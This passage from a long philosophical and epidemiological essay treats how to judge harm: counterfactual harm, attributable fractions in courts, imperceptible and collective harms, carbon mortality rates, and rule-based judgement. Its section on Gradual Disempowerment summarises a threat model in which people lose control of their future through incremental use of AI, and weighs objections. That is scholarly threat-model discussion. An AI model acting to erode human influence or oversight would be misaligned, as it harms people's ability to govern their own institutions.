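Patients' preferences can also help. Suppose half of patients would choose the drug, and outside the trial everyone gets their choice and recovers. Those who would choose the drug then account for all the recoveries in the trial's treated group, so nobody who would refuse the drug recovers on it. These patients recover without it, so the drug harms exactly half of all patients. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that whenever such evidence fixes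 the harmed share at an exact figure above zero, the treatment either harms nobody or helps nobody among patients with the same preference. A doctor could then decide whom to treat by asking patients what they would choose.

For a recurring complaint such as migraine, a doctor can give one patient a drug one month and a placebo the next. Comparing the two months shows the drug's effect on her if her response doesn't depend on the date and the first month's treatment doesn't affect the second month. This method would not work for a fatal drug, or for the effects of forty years of drinking water.

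Researchers can also narrow the range by making assumptions. They might assume that the treatment never harms anyone, or that it leaves patients in the same order from sickest to healthiest. In the half-and-half trial, either assumption implies that the treatment affects nobody. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) points out that such assumptions can't be tested, because they concern how two outcomes are related in the same person, and nobody can observe both.

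### Fifty cases that nobody can identify

The expected number of cases in the town is 1,000 with the old lining and 1,050 with the new one. Suppose evidence from enough other towns has established that the difference is real. The excess is then 50 cases, or 4.8% of the total, but no patient can find out whether hers is one of them.

The 50 is also a net figure, the number of residents the lining gave the disease minus the number it protected. By the formula above, the lining could have given the disease to anywhere between 50 and 1,050 residents, but 1,050 is possible only if it protected 1,000 others. That is far-fetched for a lining that slowly poisons the water, so this example assumes that it protects nobody.

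The chance that a given patient owes her illness to the lining may be much higher than 4.8%. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next twenty years, 24 of them get leukaemia, when 18 cases would have been expected without the radiation. If the radiation caused mutations that led to six of the cases and had nothing to do with the other 18, it contributed to a quarter of the 24 cases.

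But perhaps the radiation caused everyone who was going to get leukaemia to get it five years early. Six of the 24 cases occurred in the last five years of the twenty-year period, and without the radiation they would have occurred after the period ended. The other 18 people would still have fallen ill within the period, but five years later. The count is again 24 instead of 18, yet the radiation harmed all 24 people.

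So the excess share is a minimum for the probability of causation, which is the chance that the exposure contributed to a given case. For the pipes, this probability could be anything from 4.8% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 1,000 patients fell ill sooner than they would have without the exposure. Narrowing the range would require finding out how the disease develops, and counting more patients would not help.

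Following people for longer can widen the gap between the share of deaths a disease caused and the excess share, which counts only deaths that would not otherwise have happened by the end of follow-up. Greenland and Robins consider Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. Rabies killed all of them, but 120 years after infection they would all have been dead anyway, so by then the excess share is zero.

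Greenland and Robins suggest that public health researchers often do better to estimate how many years of healthy life people lose on average to an exposure. This estimate requires a good comparison group but no theory of how the disease develops. It would be enough for reviewers judging whether the lining was worth $2 million, because they need to know the total harm, not who was harmed.

### How courts respond

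In most civil cases, the person who sued must show that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the injury would otherwise have happened later or not at all, so an exposure that only makes an illness start earlier still counts.

Lawyers often argue from the relative risk $R$, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people. The excess share of the exposed group's risk is $(R-1)/R$, which is above 50% only when $R$ is above 2. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists American decisions that discuss this threshold. In one decision from 2001, a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony in a breast implant case, noting that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if it shows a relative risk above 2.

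For the lining, $R$ is 1.05. Under this rule none of the 1,050 patients could win, and the town would pay nothing for the 50 extra illnesses. The town would still pay nothing if there had been 1,900 cases with the new lining. With 2,100 cases it could owe damages to every patient, although 1,000 of them would have fallen ill anyway.

As long as the exposure protects nobody, the excess share is a minimum, so a relative risk above 2 is good evidence for a claimant, but one below 2 does not show that her case was probably unrelated to the exposure. Greenland and Robins therefore argue that using the excess share to apply a 50% rule is biased against claimants. The manual on scientific evidence for American judges has moved in the same direction. One court cited its 1994 edition for the threshold of 2, but the third edition's chapter *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis,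 2011) gives earlier onset as a reason why the doubling rule can mislead.

Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), written from the defence side, replies that epidemiologists can calculate a separate relative risk for each period after exposure. That could reveal some, but not all, cases of early onset. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. If unexposed people die at a constant 5% a year, exposed people die at 10% a year. The ratio is 2 in every period, which suggests that the exposure caused half the deaths, even though it shortened every life.

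The better defence of the threshold is that claimants bear the burden of proof. If the probability could be anything from 4.8% to 100%, a resident has not shown that it is above 50%. That is a reason to reject her claim, but not to conclude that the lining probably did her no harm.

Senator Orrin Hatch proposed in the 1980s that everyone with the disease should receive the attributable share of a full award. If each illness deserved $1 million, each patient in the town would get about $47,600. The town would pay $50 million in total, the same as full compensation for 50 people, and more than enough to deter it from saving $2 million. But most of the money would go to people whose illness the town hadn't caused, and the town would pay too little if the lining had also hastened the other cases.

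In 1980 California's Supreme Court also accepted proportional payment where the uncertainty was about who had caused the harm. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent a miscarriage. DES can cause cancer in daughters, but only after at least ten or twelve years. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and nobody could tell which company's pills her mother had taken.

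Justice Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, started from an older case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and one hit him in the eye. The court had made both liable unless one could clear himself. That rule was less suitable for 200 companies, most of which were not in court. Mosk's majority allowed Sindell to proceed if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it showed that it had not made the pills. One reason was that the companies had helped to make proof unavailable by marketing a drug with such delayed effects.

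Justice Richardson correctly objected in dissent that, in a single case, a company could have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the plaintiff's injury. But over a hundred cases, a company with 10% of the market probably made the pills in about ten. If it pays a tenth of the damages in each case, its total bill is roughly what it would owe if every pill could be traced.

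Market-share liability would not help the town's residents. It divides the damages among companies that made a harmful product, but a plaintiff must still show that the product made her ill. The residents know who fitted the lining but not whether it caused their disease.

### When a second cause was waiting

The leading philosophical account of harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. On this counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. This explains, for example, why death harms people whose remaining years would have been happy.

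The account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme who dies from a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. If the shell would have killed him, the bullet shortened his life by only ten seconds, so the account implies that the harm was trivial. The philosopher Alastair Norcross describes a furious man who chokes someone he would otherwise have torn apart. The account implies that the choking did no harm.

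Neil Feit's solution is that several events can harm someone together. The soldier would have lived if neither the bullet nor the shell had come. This solution is less convincing for the choking, because the worse attack never happened and so cannot be one of the events that did the harm. In *Plural harm* (2022), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg consider Feit's account fatally flawed and doubt that any appeal to joint harm will solve the problem.

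Another option is to compare what an agent did with his doing nothing, as Daniel Immerman does, which makes the choking harmful. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that this goes wrong when someone does several things at once. Suppose a man poisons a woman with one hand and gives her the antidote with the other, and she ends up mildly ill. She would have been healthy if he had done nothing, so this comparison implies that the antidote harmed her, which is an odd thing to say.

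There may also be no definite fact about what would have happened. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) argues that if physical processes involve chance, the standard theory of counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person extremely indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Avoiding this requires a theory that lets us ignore atypical possibilities.

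Consequentialism compares an act with every option the agent had, so a reviewer judging whether the act was right can avoid some of these disputes. The man could have walked away, so choking his victim was wrong even if he would otherwise have done something worse. The gunner is harder to condemn by results, because holding his fire would have given the soldier only ten more seconds of life. But if the gunner had no reason to expect the shell, his shot was likely to take decades from the soldier's life, and a test based on expected value would take that into account.

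### Prevented disasters and replaceable people

Greenland and Robins note that prevention has the same logic as causation, with the absence of the protection treated as the cause. Researchers can therefore study prevented disasters, such as the explosion that the safety inspector's new valve averted, in the same way as harms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 factories with the old valve explode in a year, compared with 5 of 1,000 similar factories with the new one. Then the new valves prevented about 15 explosions, although nobody can say at which factories. If each valve cost $10,000, preventing each explosion cost about $670,000.

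The inspector could also keep the old valve and test it on a bench at the highest pressure the factory later reached. If it burst, that would be strong evidence that she had prevented an explosion in this particular factory. This is Holland's scientific solution, and it assumes the valve would have behaved in the factory as it did on the bench.

A precaution against a single event is harder to judge when everyone takes it. In the late 1990s, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and critics noted that countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. But those countries used some of the software that others had repaired, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

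An act may also make little difference because someone else would have done it. Suppose a surgeon saves 50 lives a year in a job where the next-best candidate would have saved 48. If that candidate leaves medicine, her taking the job saves two extra lives a year. If he instead fills a vacancy elsewhere that would have stayed empty, and saves 48 lives a year there, it saves 50 extra. Her patients' records are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

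People often defend harmful work by saying that someone else would do it. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. George should probably accept if he is judged by the difference he makes. Williams thought that this ignores George's special responsibility for what he himself does. In other cases the defence is exaggerated because others would do only part of the work. If an arms dealer stops selling 100 rifles a year and his rivals sell 80 more, his trade was adding 20 rifles a year.

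### Counterfactual harm for AI systems

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparative account into a quantity an AI system could calculate. They imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients. Treatment 1 harms nobody, and Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour it.

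They measure expected harm against a default action, which here is no treatment:

$$h=E\big[\max(0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}})\big].$$

$U$ is how well off the patient is. Taking the maximum with zero prevents benefits to some patients from cancelling harm to others. An AI system can maximise $U-\lambda h$, where a positive $\lambda$ gives extra weight to harm and makes the system choose treatment 1. Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by 2%.

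Their main theorem concerns objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the result. Under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some change in the environment after which it favours a needlessly harmful action, even if developers retrain the system. An action is needlessly harmful if another does at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is. It also matters only to people who think being killed by the treatment is worse than being killed by the disease, since a patient choosing between the two treatments has a 20% chance of dying with either.

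Calculating $h$ also requires more than trial results. Under the earlier formula, with survival rates of 80% and 50%, either treatment could harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The figures of 0% and 10% come from Richens and colleagues' assumptions about how the treatments work. $h$ also depends on the choice of default. If treatment 1 is the default and treatment 2 kills patients at random, treatment 2 harms 16% of patients, because 80% of those it kills would have survived with treatment 1.

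Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off than some default level of wellbeing. They use a more elaborate definition of causation, designed for cases such as pre-emption. Richens and colleagues reply that this approach sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute for all but simple models, so it can't be applied to their own drug-dose example.

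Sawant and Stensrud criticise a version of counterfactual harm that counts how many people are worse off. They describe three hypothetical ways to manage latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Results, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
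| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

However each patient's potential outcomes are related, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment. A hospital that adopted each new treatment because it helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if it had never treated them. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility instead, which always gives a consistent ranking.

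The objection applies to counting people, which treats avoiding death and avoiding nausea as equal gains, but not to $U-\lambda h$ with a fixed default. That formula weighs the size of each loss and gives every action a single score, so its ranking of actions cannot be circular.

Both ways of measuring harm remain in use. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both the size of the harm and the share of people harmed, but concentrates on the share, to discourage AI systems from choosing actions that raise the average outcome but harm many people. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to use an AI system's behaviour to bound the expected harm of its decisions under its own internal model. If that model left out the disease, the system could recommend the cheap lining while predicting no harm.

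## Add up harms too small to notice one by one

The new pipe lining causes about 50 illnesses in the town, but it raises each resident's risk too little for anyone to notice. A reviewer who considers the residents one at a time may conclude that the lining has done none of them any real harm, and therefore that it has done no real harm.

### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known example of the mistake of ignoring harms too small to notice. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every torturer turns a switch a thousand times a day. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. If an act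 were wrong only when some victim could notice its effect, none of the torturers would be acting wrongly in the second case.

Parfit blames this kind of verdict on mistakes in "moral mathematics". People ignore tiny or imperceptible effects, even when they fall on a great many people. They also ignore tiny chances. A nuclear engineer who dismissed every one-in-a-million risk could soon cause a catastrophe, because a reactor has many components and runs every day. And people consider only single acts. If two men shoot me at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed me, neither man made a difference, though together they killed me.

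Dividing the total equally among everyone involved is also a mistake. Suppose four people can save a hundred miners, and a fifth joins them instead of saving ten people elsewhere. An equal share credits him with saving twenty lives, but his joining saved nobody and the ten others died.

Parfit argues that pain can get worse without the person in pain noticing. He imagines a thousand thirsty men in a desert and a thousand people who each add a pint to a shared water cart. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice once he has a tenth of a pint to drink. If unnoticeable changes never relieved thirst, going from a tenth of a pint to a full pint in such steps would not relieve it either, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that someone can mind his pain slightly less without realising it.

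Parfit knew that many people would resist this conclusion. They think that a lone torturer who presses the button once, when the victims already have similar pain from natural causes, does nothing wrong. So in 1984 he preferred to condemn the thousand torturers for what they do together. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why a torturer whose act made no difference should count as a member of the group that did the harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz would count anyone who intends to take part in a joint project, but drivers who together warm the climate have no such project. By 1988 Parfit had withdrawn the appeal to groups and argued that it is enough to ask what each person should do given the likely effects.

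### How many people a reviewer would have to follow

Counting cases across a population can reveal harm that no resident could feel, but only if the population is large enough. To compare risks $p_1$ and $p_2$, a reviewer needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people in each group. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. With risks of 1.00% and 1.05%,

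$$n\approx\frac{7.84\times 0.02029}{0.0005^2}\approx 636{,}000.$$

The reviewer would have to follow the residents of more than six towns of this size with the new lining, and more than six with the old one, for their whole lives.

If she compares just one town of each kind, she has only about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. She would get a null result about 80% of the time if the lining does this much harm, and 95% of the time if it does none. After a null result, someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of harm only from 50% to about 46%. Even if the two towns had the same number of cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from 88 fewer cases to 88 more, which includes the 50 illnesses. Knowing the old risk exactly, perhaps from national records, would raise her chance of detecting the harm only to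 about 36%.

Repeating small reviews can make people more confident in the wrong answer. If seven pairs of towns each conducted a review, on average only one or two reviews would find a significant difference. Someone who counted the results would probably conclude that the lining was safe, although pooling the same data would give about an 84% chance of detecting the harm.

Harm is harder to detect when it is spread across more people. If the same 50 illnesses occurred among ten times as many people, the difference in risk would be a tenth as large. A study would need about a hundred times as many people to detect it, but only ten times as many would have drunk the water. So a reviewer may have to rely on other evidence, such as what happened to people who swallowed much larger doses. She must then decide whether a small dose does a proportionate amount of harm or none at all. A similar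 question arises about small contributions to a large harm.

### Does a single contribution do any harm?

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines thousands of factories whose pollution spreads so widely that no one breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Together they make many people ill, but each owner can say that one molecule makes no difference to anybody's health. Kagan replies that if enough molecules cause an illness, some molecule must be the one that makes a person ill. An owner who doesn't know whether one of his molecules will do this imposes a small risk of serious harm.

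Kagan illustrates the argument with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. If 75 people buy a chicken today, he would have ordered 25 fewer had any one of them not bought hers. If 67 people buy one, no single purchase affects his order. A shopper who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of changing his order by 25 chickens, so her expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it.

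The general argument rests on a simple identity. Let $H(k)$ be the total harm when $k$ people act. Then

$$H(N)-H(0)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[H(k)-H(k-1)\big].$$

If the left side is positive, at least one step on the right must be positive. If someone is equally likely to be at any step, the expected harm of her act is the average harm per act.

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know too much for that second claim to hold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. Suppose sales follow a normal distribution around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one more purchase takes him from 18,000 to 18,001 is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplied by 5,000 extra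 shirts, this gives an expected effect of about 0.00000006 of a shirt, even though Richard prints more than one shirt for each he sells. Budolfson thinks surplus stock makes farms similarly insensitive to a single purchase of meat.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that surplus stock moves the thresholds but doesn't remove them. The shirt buyer can ignore her effect because she knows both Richard's threshold and his usual sales. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds for chickens, especially since lower profits may discourage farmers from entering the business years later. Even an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough to count against buying one if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners.

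The buyer's chance of triggering an order depends on how uncertain she is about total sales compared with the distance between thresholds. If sales could easily vary by several hundred and the butcher reorders after every 25, her chance is very close to 1 in 25. If the only threshold is six standard deviations from expected sales, she can ignore it. Hedden's reply is more convincing for a national market with many independent producers than for elections, where polls can show that one candidate is far ahead. In a close election, even a tiny chance of changing the result may still matter a great deal. Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans affected, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting.

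Budolfson's objection would apply even if every collective harm had thresholds, but Nefsky doubts that they all do. She argues in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that some individual acts have no chance of making a difference. Against this, Kagan imagines asking the torturers' victim at each setting whether he is in pain. He says no at the bottom and yes at the top, so his answer must change somewhere, and Kagan infers that the settings just before and after the change feel different. But someone near a vague boundary may answer differently about two states that feel the same. Hedden reports that Nefsky also accuses Kagan of dismissing the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, though removing enough grains does. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, grants that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but points out that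 they don't show his conclusion is false.

Hedden therefore offers a different argument for it. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first. Since the last is more painful, at least one step must increase the pain, even if the victim can't tell which. Similarly, two people can look equally tall when one is slightly taller.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, does not rely on that claim about "exactly as painful". He compares two lotteries. In the first, the victim gets a setting drawn at random from 0 to 999, each equally likely. In the second, he gets one setting higher than the number drawn. If no single step makes him worse off, then the second lottery is no worse for him whatever the draw, so switching him to it should be permissible. But both lotteries give him the same chance of every setting from 1 to 999.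 The only difference is that the second replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, which is plainly worse for him. So either some step does make him worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is certain not to leave anyone worse off.

In both cases the torturers lose their defence that nobody could feel what each of them did. Elga says he is not answering people like Budolfson, who claim only that an individual's chance of making a difference is too small to matter. That claim requires estimates of both the chance and the harm.

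### Deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide

Several researchers have made such estimates for greenhouse gases. In an early one, published in 2011, the philosopher John Nolt put the average American's lifetime emissions at about one two-billionth of current and near-term global emissions. If those global emissions kill or seriously harm four billion people over the next thousand years, the average American's share is two people. Dividing the total this way gives the effect of one person's emissions only if harm rises in proportion to emissions. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome estimated that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country cause many people small losses of healthy life that add up to more than six months.

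Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many deaths one extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause by 2100. He added deaths from changes in temperature to a standard model of the economy and climate, then compared the expected number of deaths with and without that tonne. His central estimate is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. An average American emits 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime, which at that rate would cause 0.29 expected deaths.

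This figure assumes that the world warms by 4.1 °C by 2100. A given rise in temperature kills more people when the world is already hot, so the same tonne causes less than half as many deaths if warming stops at 2.4 °C. Bressler excludes deaths from floods, crop failure or war, and all deaths after 2100. His range is wide, from −0.000171 to 0.000678 deaths per tonne. At the low end, an extra tonne saves lives on balance, presumably because milder winters prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause.

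Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, made a much rougher estimate that includes deaths from hunger, disease and violence. He expects burning a trillion tonnes of carbon to cause about a billion premature deaths over one or two centuries. That is one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or per 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, since each tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is close to Bressler's figure, but partly by coincidence, because the two estimates count different causes of death over different periods.

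Researchers have more recently applied this kind of reasoning to a single project, the Scarborough gas development in Western Australia. According to 21st Century Weather's *Totally Cooked research special measuring the impacts of new fossil fuel projects*, it will produce 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and lead to 484 additional heat-related deaths in Europe. At the standard rate of about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, the project will warm the world by about 0.0004 °C, which is too little for anyone to feel or detect in a temperature record. In ANU's *New WA fossil fuel site will have major impact*, the climate scientist Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick says that emissions from most new Australian fossil fuel projects are described as "negligible".

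| Estimate | Deaths included | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per death |
|---|---|---|
| Bressler, 4.1 °C of warming | Temperature-related, worldwide, to 2100 | 4,434 |
| Bressler, 2.4 °C of warming | Temperature-related, worldwide, to 2100 | 9,318 |
| Parncutt | Poverty-related, worldwide, over one to two centuries | about 3,700 (range 1,200 to 12,000) |
| Scarborough study | Heat-related, Europe only, to 2100 | about 1.8 million |

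At Bressler's central rate, Scarborough's emissions would cause about 198,000 deaths, roughly 400 times the European figure. Part of the gap arises because Europe has less than a tenth of the world's people, and many of the deaths Bressler predicts would be in hotter and poorer countries. His very warm scenario probably accounts for part of it too, so reviewers should not treat any of these rates as settled. The estimates also all rest on the assumption that none of the emissions would have occurred without Scarborough, although other producers might have sold some of the gas anyway.

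Even an uncertain rate can help someone judge a single act. A 50-kilometre drive that emits 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide causes about 0.0000023 deaths at Bressler's central rate, or one death for every 440,000 such drives. If each death takes away ten years of life, the drive takes about twelve minutes of life from other people. That loss may be justified when the driver is visiting a sick friend, but it is harder to justify when the drive only relieves slight boredom.

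Because weather is chaotic, the drive will also change when and where later storms strike. These effects cancel out in expected value, like Greaves's unforeseeable dictators, but the harm from warming does not. In *Against Denialism* (2019), Broome argues that an individual's emissions certainly do expected harm, whether or not they do actual harm.

### When to judge the pattern instead of the act

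A test that ignores small effects gives people a reason to divide up their actions. If a regulator ignores any project that warms the world by less than 0.001 °C, it will approve Scarborough, and the owner of a project ten times as large can submit it in ten parts. Whenever dividing an action would change the verdict, reviewers should judge all the parts together. Judging by expected harm avoids this problem as long as reviewers count every part, because the total is the same however someone divides the action.

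Reviewers should also judge the whole pattern of acts when one person or institution controls it. Each torturer in the Bad Old Days chose all thousand turns of his switch, so nobody would accept a separate defence of each turn. A town council decides for one town, but a national regulator that approves the lining may be deciding for two hundred, so the relevant number for the regulator is 10,000 illnesses. The regulator can also pool the towns' records and detect an effect that most of the towns would miss on their own.

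A bad pattern doesn't make every act within it bad, though. Ambulance trips, for example, add to the same warming as pleasure drives. A person can also contribute to a successful group without achieving anything. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, discuss Nefsky's example of three people who find two starving hikers beside a vending machine. Granola bars cost $4 each, and the machine gives no change. One person has $5, another has $10 and the third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars together, and adding the quarter doesn't get them a fourth. A reviewer who judged only the group would give all three credit for feeding the hikers. Nye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a person's reason to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefit of her contribution.

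So reviewers will often need to measure the total harm from a pattern of acts and then work out how much one more act adds. Bressler's rate per tonne estimates this added harm. The added harm can differ from the average harm per act, and it changes when other people change their behaviour, as the figures for the two warming scenarios show. People who follow a rule can skip the calculation, but whoever writes the rule still has to consider the total harm.

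### Gradual disempowerment

For some patterns, nobody knows how much harm to expect from a single act. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI. A company replaces its customer service staff with AI, a ministry lets an AI system draft regulations, and a lonely person spends his evenings with an AI companion. Each decision may save money or please the person who makes it, and someone who reviewed only that decision might find nothing wrong.

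Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize power. In their account, economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied, and formal controls such as elections may become less effective. Losing influence in one area can lead to losing it in another, for instance when companies that no longer depend on workers use their profits to influence laws. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because a company that keeps its human staff may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

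The main objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems did what their users wanted, they could warn people about the danger and help them agree on limits. Pensioners and shareholders already have income and political influence without working. So if people lost control, it would have to be either because AI systems served their users badly, which tests of individual systems might detect, or because people failed to use the power they still had.

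This objection gives a good reason to doubt that these decisions must add up to disaster, but a weaker reason to think that reviewing each one separately would be enough. An AI system could serve every company faithfully while speeding up a race that all of them would prefer to stop. The pensioner example is also weak evidence, because pensioners live in countries whose governments still depend on other people's work. More useful evidence would come from tracking whole societies, including the share of national income that goes to human workers, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and whether governments still change course when voters object. If both shares fell sharply and governments remained as responsive as before, the objection would look much stronger.

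## Judge conduct by rules and standards of care

When a company replaces its staff with AI, neither the company nor anyone reviewing its decision can calculate how much that decision adds to a society-wide change. A reviewer can instead check whether the company followed the rules that applied to it, such as telling its customers the truth. Where no rule settled the matter, she can ask whether the company took enough care. Both tests are process-based, so she can apply them without waiting for results.

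### Why consequentialists want rules

Someone who cares only about consequences may still want to judge people by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes a theory in which an act is wrong if it is forbidden by rules chosen for their good consequences, so an act can be wrong even if it happens to do good.

The entry gives four reasons why people should not make each decision by calculating its effects. They often don't know what the effects will be, and finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth. Even when they have the facts, they make mistakes, especially in their own favour. And if everyone knew that others would break a promise whenever a calculation supported it, people might stop trusting each other, though philosophers disagree about whether this would happen.

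Delay makes biased calculation more tempting. A liar usually benefits at once, while the damage to trust comes later and falls mostly on others. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) says that people under pressure easily "cook" their thinking until a lie seems to do more good than harm. He therefore divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they were brought up with and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they choose those principles, and settle conflicts between them, by working out what is best for everyone affected. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only critical thinking. A "prole", Hare's name for someone incapable of critical thinking, would have to get all their principles from other people. Everyone else has some traits of both, and Hare says that how far we should trust our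 own calculations depends on how well we know ourselves.

In one of Hare's examples, he smuggles a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lies to the guards. He is sure that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. So a reviewer who follows Hare can praise people for having a strong aversion to lying without judging every lie to be wrong.

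McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would need critical thinking very often. The town that bought the cheap pipe lining had duties to save public money and to protect health, and these conflicted in its first decision. In such cases, a reviewer can still use rules to identify which considerations the officials should have weighed, but not to determine which should have prevailed.

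A more theoretical worry is that rule consequentialism collapses into judging each act by its effects. If stealing would do more good in some situation, a rule that allowed it there would seem better than a plain ban. With enough exceptions, the rules would permit exactly the same acts as case-by-case calculation. The usual reply is that people have to learn the rules and apply them to themselves, and long lists of exceptions are hard to teach and give people excuses. In the encyclopedia's example, a simple code is worth $n$ once people accept it, minus 1 for the burden of teaching it. A more complicated code is worth $n+5$, minus 7 for teaching. The simple code is therefore better overall, at $n-1$ compared with $n-2$.

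### Duties that do not depend on results

W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, thought that duties such as keeping promises and not harming others are basic, so they don't need a principle about good results to justify them. One duty can still outweigh another. Immanuel Kant was stricter about lying. In a 1797 essay, he considers a murderer who asks whether your friend is in your house. You lie and say that your friend has gone out, not knowing that he really has. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, Kant holds you responsible for the death, but he would not blame you for the consequences of telling the truth.

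Few people accept Kant's view that you should tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. But duties of honesty have a practical advantage for someone judging conduct, because whether a person said what she believed depends only on what she said and believed at the time. A reviewer may struggle to find out what she believed, but waiting decades to see the consequences would not make that easier.

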